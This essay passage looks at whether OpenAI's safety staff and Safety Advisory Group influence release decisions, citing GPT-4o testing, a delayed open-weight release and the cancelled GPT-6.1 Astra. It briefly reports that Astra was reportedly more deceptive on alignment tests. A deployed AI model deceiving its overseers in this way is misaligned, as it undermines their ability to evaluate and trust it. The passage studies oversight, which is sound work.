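OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a useful comparison because the company did not delay it. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a week, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

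In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of two models that anyone would be able to download and modify. He said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it couldn't take the models back once they were public. The company released them about three weeks later. According to the models' safety report, staff had trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that this version didn't reach the "High" danger level, the lower of the two in OpenAI's framework. This is unusually clear evidence of the group's role in a release, but it shows the group clearing the models, and it isn't publicly known who asked for the delay.

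The two delays that Zico Kolter described in court came from the board's Safety and Security Committee. Safety staff may have prompted them, but his quoted testimony doesn't establish this.

The strongest case of a control unit changing what a lab does is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled its release because the model did badly on alignment tests and was reportedly more deceptive. This means someone at OpenAI ran tests that could embarrass the company, and leadership acted on the results. OpenAI hasn't said whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the cancellation or whether anyone in leadership opposed it.

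If safety staff insisted and leadership reluctantly gave way, the case shows that safety staff had power. If everyone agreed at once, it shows that leadership was listening but not what would have happened in a dispute. Leadership also had its own reasons to be careful, since OpenAI was under public scrutiny and a deceptive model is both dangerous and a bad product. A harder test would be a model that did everything customers wanted but could also help someone make a biological weapon, because safety staff would then be asking leadership to give up a product that worked.

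OpenAI could help to settle this by publishing how often its Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay each year and how often leadership agreed. A high rate of agreement could be misleading, because the group may have learned to recommend only what leadership will accept. The figures would be more informative if the group recorded each member's opinion separately before learning what leadership wanted.
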